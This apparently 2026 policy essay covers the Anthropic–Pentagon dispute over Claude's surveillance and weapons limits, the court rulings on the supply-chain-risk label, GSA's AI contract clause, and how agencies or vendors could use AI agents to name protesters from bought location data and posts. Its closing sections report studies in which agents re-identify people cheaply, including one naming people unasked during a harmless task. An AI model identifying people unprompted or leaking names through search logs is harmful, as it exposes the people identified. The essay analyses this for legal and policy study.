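That fall Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept two, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare.

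In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the negotiations, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for each limit. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued partly that the model might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but mainly that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A developer is well placed to judge its product's reliability but has no special authority on whether the law is adequate, so the Pentagon could more easily attack the surveillance limit as an attempt by a company to make policy.

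According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in military operations. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. Still, the Pentagon had a reasonable practical objection, since officers cannot wait for a company's response during an operation.

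Another incident concerned the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about how its technology was used in the operation. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Since Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, asking a partner was one of its few ways to find out how the military had used Claude. The Pentagon took the question as a sign that Anthropic might interfere.

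On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

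### Why bought data mattered

A contract that permits all lawful uses adds no limits beyond those in law. The Pentagon's agencies consider it legal to buy Americans' location data, so such a contract would have left them free to analyse that data with Claude, a problem Amodei raised in his public refusal.

He gave more detail in an internal memo, which the news site The Information published in March. He wrote that near the end of the talks the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. This is only one side's account, but if it is accurate, the parties had come close to agreeing on everything except the kind of surveillance that a promise to obey the law would not restrict.

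Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, also treats bought data as the most worrying gap. The post assumes that *Carpenter* keeps some phone-location data out of the government's reach. But agencies do not apply that decision to data they buy, so under their reading the gap is wider than the post suggests.

### The terms OpenAI published

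Hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The terms it first published allowed use of its models "for all lawful purposes". Clauses on surveillance and weapons referred to particular laws and policies. The surveillance clause barred unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information, but only in line with the legal authorities it listed. It did not mention purchased data.

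A contract that relies on existing law can become weaker without anyone amending it. If Congress or the Pentagon relaxes a rule, the contract then permits what the rule used to forbid. OpenAI said it had prevented this by referring to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Astral Codex Ten disagreed, because the general permission for lawful purposes had no date attached and the later clauses did not clearly override it. Astral Codex Ten and the lawyer it consulted thought it would be very unusual to read such wording as referring only to the law in force at signing.

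OpenAI has a better argument about autonomous weapons, because its contract cites the Pentagon's directive on them by date, January 25, 2023. If the update that NSPM-11 ordered is looser, OpenAI can say the 2023 version still applies to its models, while the Pentagon can point to the general permission. A clause that spelled out the 2023 requirements in full would have left less to argue about.

On March 2, after criticism of the first terms, OpenAI announced an additional clause that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance and covers bought data. It also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a further change to the contract.

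The new clause is much stronger than a promise to obey the law. If the Pentagon used OpenAI's model to make the protest list, it could not defend itself merely by showing that it had bought the location data legally. It could still argue from the clause's opening words, "consistent with applicable laws", that the clause bars only unlawful surveillance, but a court should hesitate to adopt that reading because it would make the reference to bought data nearly useless. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" create a more realistic loophole, because an analyst looking for foreign agents in a bought dataset could say that whatever the model found out about Americans was incidental.

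OpenAI also relied on technical controls. Its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems, and its staff would stay involved. This could give it more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. But the guest post expressed doubt that these controls could enforce OpenAI's limits unless OpenAI was allowed to block some lawful uses. OpenAI had published no term that clearly allowed this.

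In May 2026, the Pentagon made agreements with eight technology companies, not including Anthropic, on AI for its classified networks. Under Hegseth's January order, each contract should permit any lawful use. A company could still have negotiated a clause about purchased data, as OpenAI did, but an outsider couldn't tell without seeing the contract.

### The supply-chain-risk designation in two courts

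On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March he formally excluded Anthropic from Pentagon supply chains under two statutes. Anthropic brought two lawsuits because challenges under the newer, 2018 statute must go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

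The older statute, Section 3252, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as hacking, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms.

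Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's only written justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Trump's order. On March 4, the day after Hegseth finalised the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language, saying they were "very close". The government first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that argument and said Anthropic might tamper with a future version. It also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another supplier.

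On September 25, two of three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held that this requires no bad motive, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

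Anthropic could not switch Claude off, but Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior in every new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". He also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. His reasoning therefore relied heavily on Anthropic's ability to train Claude and control future versions, as well as on its usage policy.

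The two decisions are compatible as readings of different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. They are harder to reconcile on the government's motive, because Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, whereas Katsas thought the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and would have required deceptive conduct. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI faces that risk, because if its safety systems blocked a lawful use, they would deny the Pentagon a function of the product. Under Katsas's reading, that could be enough for the label, even if OpenAI had described those systems openly. The technology trade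 association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors with more uncertainty.

The decision also affects intermediaries, because the 2018 statute lets the Pentagon bar subcontracts as well as direct purchases. An integrator that builds on a model with strict limits might have to rebuild its product if the Pentagon excludes the developer. It can avoid that risk by choosing a model whose developer sets no limits. The Pentagon's own use of AI would then be no more restricted than before.

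On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still pending in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

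Other agencies are still buying from Anthropic. In late October, GSA expanded its agreement with the company to give federal agencies 40 percent off Claude usage with no minimum purchase, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). The expanded agreement seems inconsistent with Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude, but it does not contradict the D.C. Circuit's ruling, which concerned the Pentagon's systems.

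### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that nobody elected Anthropic's managers, who could revise their limits at any time, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned in court of a "very real prospect of new red lines". A military that depends on several developers could also face different rules for each model. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

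Anthropic answered that it was declining to sell its product for two purposes, not making military decisions. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth told the company that its concerns were "understandable" and that he had many other vendors. If he did have them, Anthropic's refusal denied the government very little.

A developer's limit restrains the government most when no other company offers a comparable model, but that is also when the democratic objection to it is strongest. When there are several good suppliers, the limit mainly determines which company gets the contract. The limit may still be worth having, because a company need not take part in something it thinks is dangerous, and its refusal can draw public attention. But it offers little protection to people whose data the government has bought.

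The democratic argument is also weaker for bought data than for most military decisions. Congress has not chosen to authorise this kind of surveillance, but it has not passed the proposed ban on buying the data either. The Pentagon was defending its freedom to act on a question that elected legislators had not settled, and a supplier that refuses to help in that situation does not override any law.

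A supplier has a much weaker claim to interfere once the military relies on its model. Lives may depend on the model, and the company will rarely know enough about the operation to judge it. Clear limits agreed before the sale, with a fixed period for moving to another supplier if the agreement ends, would protect both sides better than a right to approve individual uses.

### The General Services Administration's clause

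GSA tried to settle how government terms relate to developers' terms with a standard contract clause. It published the first draft on March 6, 2026, a week after Trump's order against Anthropic. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required contracting officers to put the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. According to an alert on JD Supra (2026), the clause also covered AI that a contractor used to perform its work, even if the government never received the AI.

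The March draft would have overridden usage policies directly. It licensed the government to use the AI for any lawful purpose and barred the AI from refusing a task because of the vendor's discretionary policies. A developer with limits like Anthropic's would have had to give them up to accept those terms.

After industry objections, GSA published a revised proposal in June that focused on protecting government data in large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several concessions, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix problems before GSA ended a contract for cause. But *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the flow-down clause still covered developers, operators, integrators and service providers throughout the supply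 chain, including companies with no government contract.

The final version took effect on October 19, 2026. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", which departs from the agency's usual purchasing rules and applies until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

The flow-down duties in GSA's policy are narrower than those proposed in June. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the duties apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this, writing that obligations should follow the data rather than "the model's authorship". A cloud company that runs a model on an agency's files would be covered, but a developer that only supplies a finished model to an integrator and never sees the agency's data may not be.

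When the clause applies, it takes precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This could leave an integrator with conflicting obligations. For example, an agency might have a contractual right to use a model for surveillance while the integrator's licence from the developer forbids it. The precedence rule would resolve the conflict between the agency and the integrator. But if the clause did not flow down to the developer, the developer could still hold the integrator to the licence terms and end the licence.

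The precedence rule displaces only terms that conflict with the clause. A developer's ban on mass surveillance would conflict with a right to any lawful use, like the one in the March draft, but not with a duty to keep government data secure. Will's account of the final clause mentions neither that right nor the rule against policy-based refusals, which is weak evidence that GSA dropped them. An agency could also obtain a right to any lawful use through a separate contract term, as Hegseth required at the Pentagon.

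Other parts of the final clause affect how a developer may build limits into the model. The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. It must tell the government within seven days about changes that significantly weaken the model's safeguards or degrade its performance. A version that refuses work it used to do might count as degraded. The government may test the model for bias, safety and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time.

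GSA also removed much of the March draft's coverage of contractors' own AI. The final clause generally does not apply when a contractor uses AI only on its internal systems and the government neither receives the AI nor has access to it, though a contracting officer can decide otherwise. The clause might therefore not cover a frontier model used by the vendor of the protest list, and the vendor's agreement with the model's developer might contain the only contractual limits on the model.

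If the vendor used the ordinary commercial service, the developer could monitor that use more closely than Anthropic could monitor Claude Gov. But the developer would see a data company asking about phones and addresses, and those requests might not reveal that the vendor's customer was a government agency.

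## Buying the answer: frontier AI analysis as a service

Skilled investigators have long been able to identify the person behind an anonymous phone record or internet account, but the work took hours, so they saved it for important targets. In several 2026 studies, AI agents, which are language models that can search the web and carry out many steps by themselves, did similar work for a few dollars a person. With agents like these, a company could realistically sell the finished protest list.

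### Putting a name to a phone

The closest test to the protest list is a Swiss study, *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026), which recruited 43 volunteers who gave their home and work addresses. The researchers simulated three weeks of phone locations around those addresses, imitated the flaws of a real broker's data, and added invented leisure stops. An agent then had to name each phone's owner.

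The agent worked out where each phone was at night and during working days, then found the addresses of those places. It checked a national building register to see whether the home address housed one household or many. Then it searched directories, company websites and social media for someone who matched both places, and stopped if the evidence was too weak. It returned 19 names, of which 18 were correct. Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24 on average, so trying to name the users of 10,000 phones would cost about $22,400. A 2007 study that used fixed rules and an online phone directory named about 5 percent of its subjects.

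An American agency could do worse, because real traces are often noisier and the United States may have no equally good building register. It could also do better, because real leisure stops would give an agent extra clues, whereas the invented ones only made the task harder. At a rate of one wrong name in 19, a list of a thousand would contain about 50 wrong names, although 19 names are too few to establish an error rate.

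### Identifying people from what they write

The vendor of the protest list also has social media posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After the names and links were removed from their profiles, the agent identified 226 of them and named the wrong person 25 times. These people had never hidden who they were, so they were probably easier to find than someone trying to stay anonymous.

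Results are lower on genuinely redacted text. The same researchers tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published without names. By their own judgment, it identified nine scientists correctly and two incorrectly. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews in that collection and found only 43 verified matches.

Nobody could check those matches against known answers, so Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews from real people's public web pages. The best of 15 model setups identified about 48 percent of the people. For six of the strongest setups, 18 to 45 percent of all proposed names were right, compared with 89 to 97 percent of the names marked as high confidence. An agency that buys a list therefore needs to know where the vendor set the confidence cut-off.

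It also needs to know how many of the people searched for could be found at all. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision, the share of returned names that are right:

Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people searched for who have a match in the database. Of those people, the model names a share T correctly and a share M wrongly. F is the share of people without a match whom it names anyway. Suppose T is 50 percent, M is 2 percent and F is 1 percent. If everyone has a match, 96 percent of the names are right. If only one person in a hundred has a match, 33 percent of the same model's names are right.

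A vendor can reduce false matches by naming fewer people. Lermen and colleagues' method kept 90 percent precision even when only one person in 10,000 had a match, but it then identified only about 9 percent of the people who had one. An agency that wants a complete list, or pays per name, encourages the vendor to name more people and accept more errors.

The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes an earlier audit of software that identifies who wrote a text. When the true author was not among the candidates, the software tended to choose someone from the author's demographic group. If the same thing happened with a protest list, the wrong names would disproportionately belong to people from the same demographic groups as the marchers.

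### Guessing political views

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts on subjects other than politics. The study used 3,511 members of a debating site who had stated their party and about 2,000 Reddit users who were active in partisan forums. Its accuracy score penalises both false labels and missed ones, with guessing scoring about 0.5 and perfect labelling scoring 1. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.69 on the debating site and 0.80 on Reddit. Posts about religion and science revealed more about a user's politics than posts about sports or fashion.

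Newer models may well do better, but the test was easier than an agency's task. Everyone in it belonged to one of two sides, in nearly equal numbers, and had been fairly open about which. Most people near a protest can't be sorted so clearly, and a party preference is weak evidence that someone marched.

Officials may act on weak evidence anyway. Just Security points out that an analyst may fear blame more for ignoring a flag that proves correct than for acting on one that proves false.

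### What ICE buys now

ICE already pays companies for alerts and leads about particular people, though it is often unclear how much of the work a model does. In September 2026 it awarded a Thomson Reuters subsidiary a $125 million contract to monitor a million people. Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*, reports that ICE wants to spot potential crime and fraud before they happen. According to 404 Media's *ICE to Pay Thomson Reuters $125 Million to Find ‘Voter Fraud’*, the data includes Social Security numbers, ethnicity, social media posts and locations. From 2020 to 2025, the defense company CACI ran a similar service that gave ICE continuous monitoring and alerts, drawn partly from the "deep web". The government committed about $106 million for it.

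Under a smaller contract that is more plainly about AI, ICE's deportation branch has paid AI Solutions 87 hundreds of thousands of dollars for "AI agents" that the company says find people and map their families and associates (404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* describes the procurement records). Biometric Update's *ICE’s contracting trail shows the rise of automated immigration enforcement* concludes that ICE is probably buying a tool that speeds up searches under human supervision. ICE has not disclosed how the software works or what data it uses.

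Other companies deliver addresses that a person has checked. ICE has set aside up to $180 million for private investigators who confirm where immigrants live, sometimes by watching them, according to 404 Media's *ICE Plans to Spend $180 Million on Bounty Hunters to Stalk Immigrants*. On one day in August 2026, ICE placed $57.1 million in orders with 14 firms, according to contracting records reviewed by the news site Project Salt Box and republished by Isenberg (2026) in *ICE triples its orders to the private firms hunting immigrants*.

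In October, Homeland Security announced a different kind of purchase, in which its own agents would query the data. *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Wriston and Barragán, 2026) describes a planned Penlink system that would hold wiretaps, call records, email, financial records and social media data. Agents could ask an AI assistant about all of it in plain English.

The stated purposes of these contracts are immigration enforcement and criminal investigation, but services like these could also produce a list of protesters if an official asked for one.

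### The protest list on compelled records

In this hypothetical case, ICE wants the names of people who attended the three protests so that it can choose whom to investigate. It suspects nobody of a crime. It uses a new contract that calls for AI, and no national security system is involved.

If ICE runs the model itself on records that it forces phone companies to produce, nearly every restriction survives. Under *Chatrie*, demanding those records is a search, and ICE could not get a warrant without suspicion.

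The restrictions are weakest when an agency reuses old records. Suppose ICE already holds location data, obtained with a warrant in a smuggling case, that also covers one of the marches. An agent could use a system like Penlink's to ask who else was there. A marcher would argue that a warrant to look for smugglers doesn't permit a search for protesters, but courts have not settled when a new query of old records needs a new warrant.

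ICE would also have to justify the list under the Privacy Act's ban on records of First Amendment activity. That is hard to do without a suspect, even though courts have read the law enforcement exception generously. M-25-21, the White House memorandum on using AI, presumes that this kind of tracking is high-impact, and M-25-22, its companion on buying AI, covers the contract for the model. ICE holds the data and the record of its queries, so outsiders can at least request them. A marcher who learned of the search could ask a court to stop it, though winning damages from federal officials is now very unlikely. A developer could object even if its contract requires only lawful use.

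### The protest list on bought data

No court has decided whether buying location data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, so the question is open if ICE buys the data and runs the model itself. ICE's argument that the data carries only advertising codes looks weaker after Thees and colleagues' experiment, which showed that an agent can match many location traces to names for little money. 404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool that Tracks Locations* describes one source of this data, a product that takes in billions of location points a day from hundreds of millions of phones.

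The Privacy Act covers what ICE copies and keeps but not the rest of the broker's database. An official who asks a model "which phones were at all three marches?" is searching by place and time instead of by a personal identifier, so ICE could argue that the location file is not a system of records. The Act's ban on recording First Amendment activity would still apply.

Both memoranda still apply, but ICE will find it harder to assess the quality of data that has passed through several companies. Some brokers also require secrecy, so fewer of the people ICE tracks will find out in time to sue or challenge evidence.

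A court order that bars an agency from obtaining data directly may not stop it from buying the data either. 404 Media's *ICE Appears to Be Buying Immigrants’ Tax Identifiers from a Data Broker* reports that ICE appears to have bought records of immigrants' tax identifiers for nearly $10 million, although a court had barred it from obtaining such information. Senator Ron Wyden said it looked like an attempt to get around the order.

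The developer's terms help here only if they cover bought data. Bang and Gallagher cite a New York Times report that Anthropic refused to allow its model to be used on bought data but accepted its use on classified material collected under foreign intelligence law. Wyden then asked Anthropic and three competitors whether they prohibit government customers from analysing bought data.

### The protest list from a vendor

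When the vendor holds the data, runs the model and sends ICE only a list of names, ICE has the least information about how anyone got onto the list. The Privacy Act covers the list once ICE has it, and probably any file the vendor builds for ICE, but not the vendor's main database. M-25-21 still applies because the vendor is using AI on ICE's behalf, but ICE has to test the system from outside. M-25-22 helps by requiring the contract to give ICE access for testing.

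A public records request can obtain the list, but probably not the location data, the instructions to the model or the candidates the model rejected. Someone who wants compensation must rely mainly on state law, which might help a person the model misidentified but probably not a marcher it identified correctly.

The developer's usage policy binds the vendor but not ICE, and the vendor can avoid it by choosing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Two of the five most accurate setups in Wen and Li's test used open-weight models. Telling a model to protect privacy does not reliably keep names from the vendor. On a sample of 143 interviews, this cut average accuracy from 75 to 22 percent, but in 37 percent of the cases where a model withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching, and a vendor could read it in the search log.

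In the table, "intact" means a restriction works about as well as it would if ICE had used only its own staff and data. "Weakened" means the restriction covers less or is harder to enforce.

| Restriction | ICE runs a model on compelled records | ICE runs a model on bought data | A vendor runs the model and sends names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment search law | Intact: the demand is a search | Unsettled: no court has ruled on purchases | Unsettled: the purchase question remains, and ICE can also say the vendor did the searching |
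| State action | Intact: ICE does the analysis | Intact: ICE does the analysis | Unsettled: ICE chose the targets, but the vendor searched its own data |
| Privacy Act | Intact: ICE keeps the records | Weakened: misses the broker's own database | Weakened: misses the vendor's own database |
| M-25-21 (using AI) | Intact: ICE must test and assess the model | Intact: the same duties apply | Weakened: ICE must test from outside |
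| M-25-22 (buying AI) | Intact: ICE buys the model | Intact: ICE buys the model | Intact: the order calls for AI |
| Public access to data and method | Intact: ICE holds the data and query records | Weakened: brokers may demand secrecy | Lost: the vendor holds both |
| Liability | Intact: court orders are possible, though damages are unlikely | Weakened: few people find out | Weakened: no constitutional damages from the company |
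| Developer's usage policy | Intact: even a lawful-use term forbids it | Unsettled: depends on whether the contract covers bought data | Weakened: binds only the vendor, which can switch models |

### Can an inference be a search?

A vendor might not need location data. Suppose its model used public posts, news photographs and a charity's list of donors to work out who had marched, and was usually right. The Constitution protects none of that material, yet ICE would learn something it would have needed a warrant to learn from a phone company.

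The Supreme Court has given some support to treating this as a search. In *Carpenter* it rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search", a phrase from *Kyllo*, the thermal camera case. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), five justices suggested in separate opinions that tracking a car for weeks could violate a person's privacy even though anyone might have seen each trip. The Court in *Carpenter* also gave weight to cost, because in the past police could rarely afford to follow someone for long. The same point can be made about language models, since Lermen and colleagues write that the models use clues a skilled investigator would also recognise, and that the main change is the price.

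But in both cases the police had first obtained something protected: the heat coming from a home in *Kyllo* and a phone company's location records in *Carpenter*. The Court refused to excuse them merely because they still had to interpret it. It did not hold that reasoning from public material is a search, and detectives have always reasoned that way. A rule that required a warrant depending on what the analysis revealed would also be awkward to apply. An officer could not know before asking a question whether the answer would be accurate enough to require a warrant, and a perceptive analyst might need one for the same work that a careless analyst could do without one. The rule would not cover false inferences, which reveal nothing private but may do the most harm.

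The objections to calling an inference a search are stronger when the material really is public. They are a much weaker defense of the protest list, which depends on location data, because a court can protect that data without deciding anything about inference. More of the inputs may become protected too. Lawfare notes that Justice Gorsuch thought *Chatrie* might be giving the third-party doctrine a "quiet burial", at least for information people share over smartphones. For purely public inputs, a rule like the Privacy Act's ban on records of First Amendment activity fits better than search law because it depends on what the record describes, not how the agency found out.

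### Ordering a search or buying a finished product

The vendor looks for the marchers only because ICE asks it to, much as Securus tracked phones for a Missouri sheriff. The more closely ICE specifies the work, the stronger the case for treating the search as ICE's own. A contract to watch people ICE has named leaves the company even less to decide. Vendors sometimes contribute judgment as well as data. Documented's *Thomson Reuters Analysts Process Data to Help ICE Agents Make Arrests* (2020) describes a $4 million contract that required several tiers of internal vetting.

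If a court attributes the search to ICE, the agency can no longer argue that a private party conducted it. It could still argue that the vendor was entitled to search its own records and share the results. The court would then have to decide whether a company can waive its users' privacy rights, and *Chatrie*'s reasoning favors the users.

A product that the vendor had already made would be much harder to attribute to ICE. Rahbar (2022) opens *Laundering Data* with a real example, Mobilewalla's report on the George Floyd protesters. A hypothetical company could go further by giving every phone an attendance score for every large public event and selling the scores to campaigns, insurers and police. If ICE subscribed but directed nothing, the company's sales to police would not make it a state actor under *Rendell-Baker*. In *End-Running Warrants*, Sobel considers a broader theory, under which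 the government would be responsible for conduct it induced, but concludes that it would not reach far enough.

ICE would then argue that it had learned only what a private company already knew, as the drug agent did in *Jacobsen*. That argument is weaker if a model produced the scores and no employee read them. The Sixth Circuit did let a detective open files that only software had matched, but it relied on the match being nearly certain, and an attendance score lacks that certainty.

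These rules could perversely encourage vendors to score everybody in advance, since doing so may avoid the constitutional limits that a vendor risks by answering a narrow question about three marches. Courts could remove that incentive by treating the agency's purchase of location data, raw or processed, as the search. If ICE staff typed the dates into the vendor's website themselves, the search would plainly be ICE's, and courts would not need to address state action.

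### If a state agency places the order

If a state police force, rather than ICE, orders the list, search law and the state action tests stay the same, but the Privacy Act and both federal memoranda no longer apply in any of the three arrangements. Public access depends on the state's records law.

The case for holding the vendor liable gets stronger, because marchers can sue it for damages under Section 1983 if its search counts as state action. Qualified immunity probably would not protect a vendor that works with little supervision. Montana law would also bar the police from buying the location data without legal process, but it might not bar them from buying a finished list.

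### If the model runs in a national security system

Both memoranda stop applying when the work moves to a national security system, whether the agency or a vendor runs the model, and NSPM-11 does little to replace them. The public loses most of its access if the agency classifies the work. An agency that is gathering intelligence rather than evidence of a crime can also argue more easily that it needed no warrant, so even the protection for compelled records may weaken.

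The Privacy Act's ban on records of First Amendment activity still applies, because intelligence agencies cannot exempt themselves from it. They must also follow their own framework for sensitive commercial data. A vendor's ordinary commercial service does not become a national security system just because an intelligence officer reads the results, so buying that service could still fall under M-25-21. However, intelligence agencies are exempt from that memorandum's main safeguards.

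### If nobody asked the vendor to use AI

Suppose ICE orders the names without mentioning AI, and the vendor decides to use a model. M-25-22 then probably changes from intact to mostly lost in the vendor's column of the table, and M-25-21 becomes even weaker, because ICE cannot test a model it doesn't know about. The state action question does not change, because ICE still asked for the names.

That would change if ICE had asked only for an estimate of the crowd's size and makeup. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two sets of records that shared scattered clues about one person. When the task was a harmless analysis that did not mention identifying anyone, an agent using Claude 4.5 still named the right person in 16 of 20 cases. The test was small, and the researchers ensured that every case contained a match. But the result suggests that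 a vendor could end up with the names of marchers no official had asked it to identify, and ICE could then say it had not directed that search.
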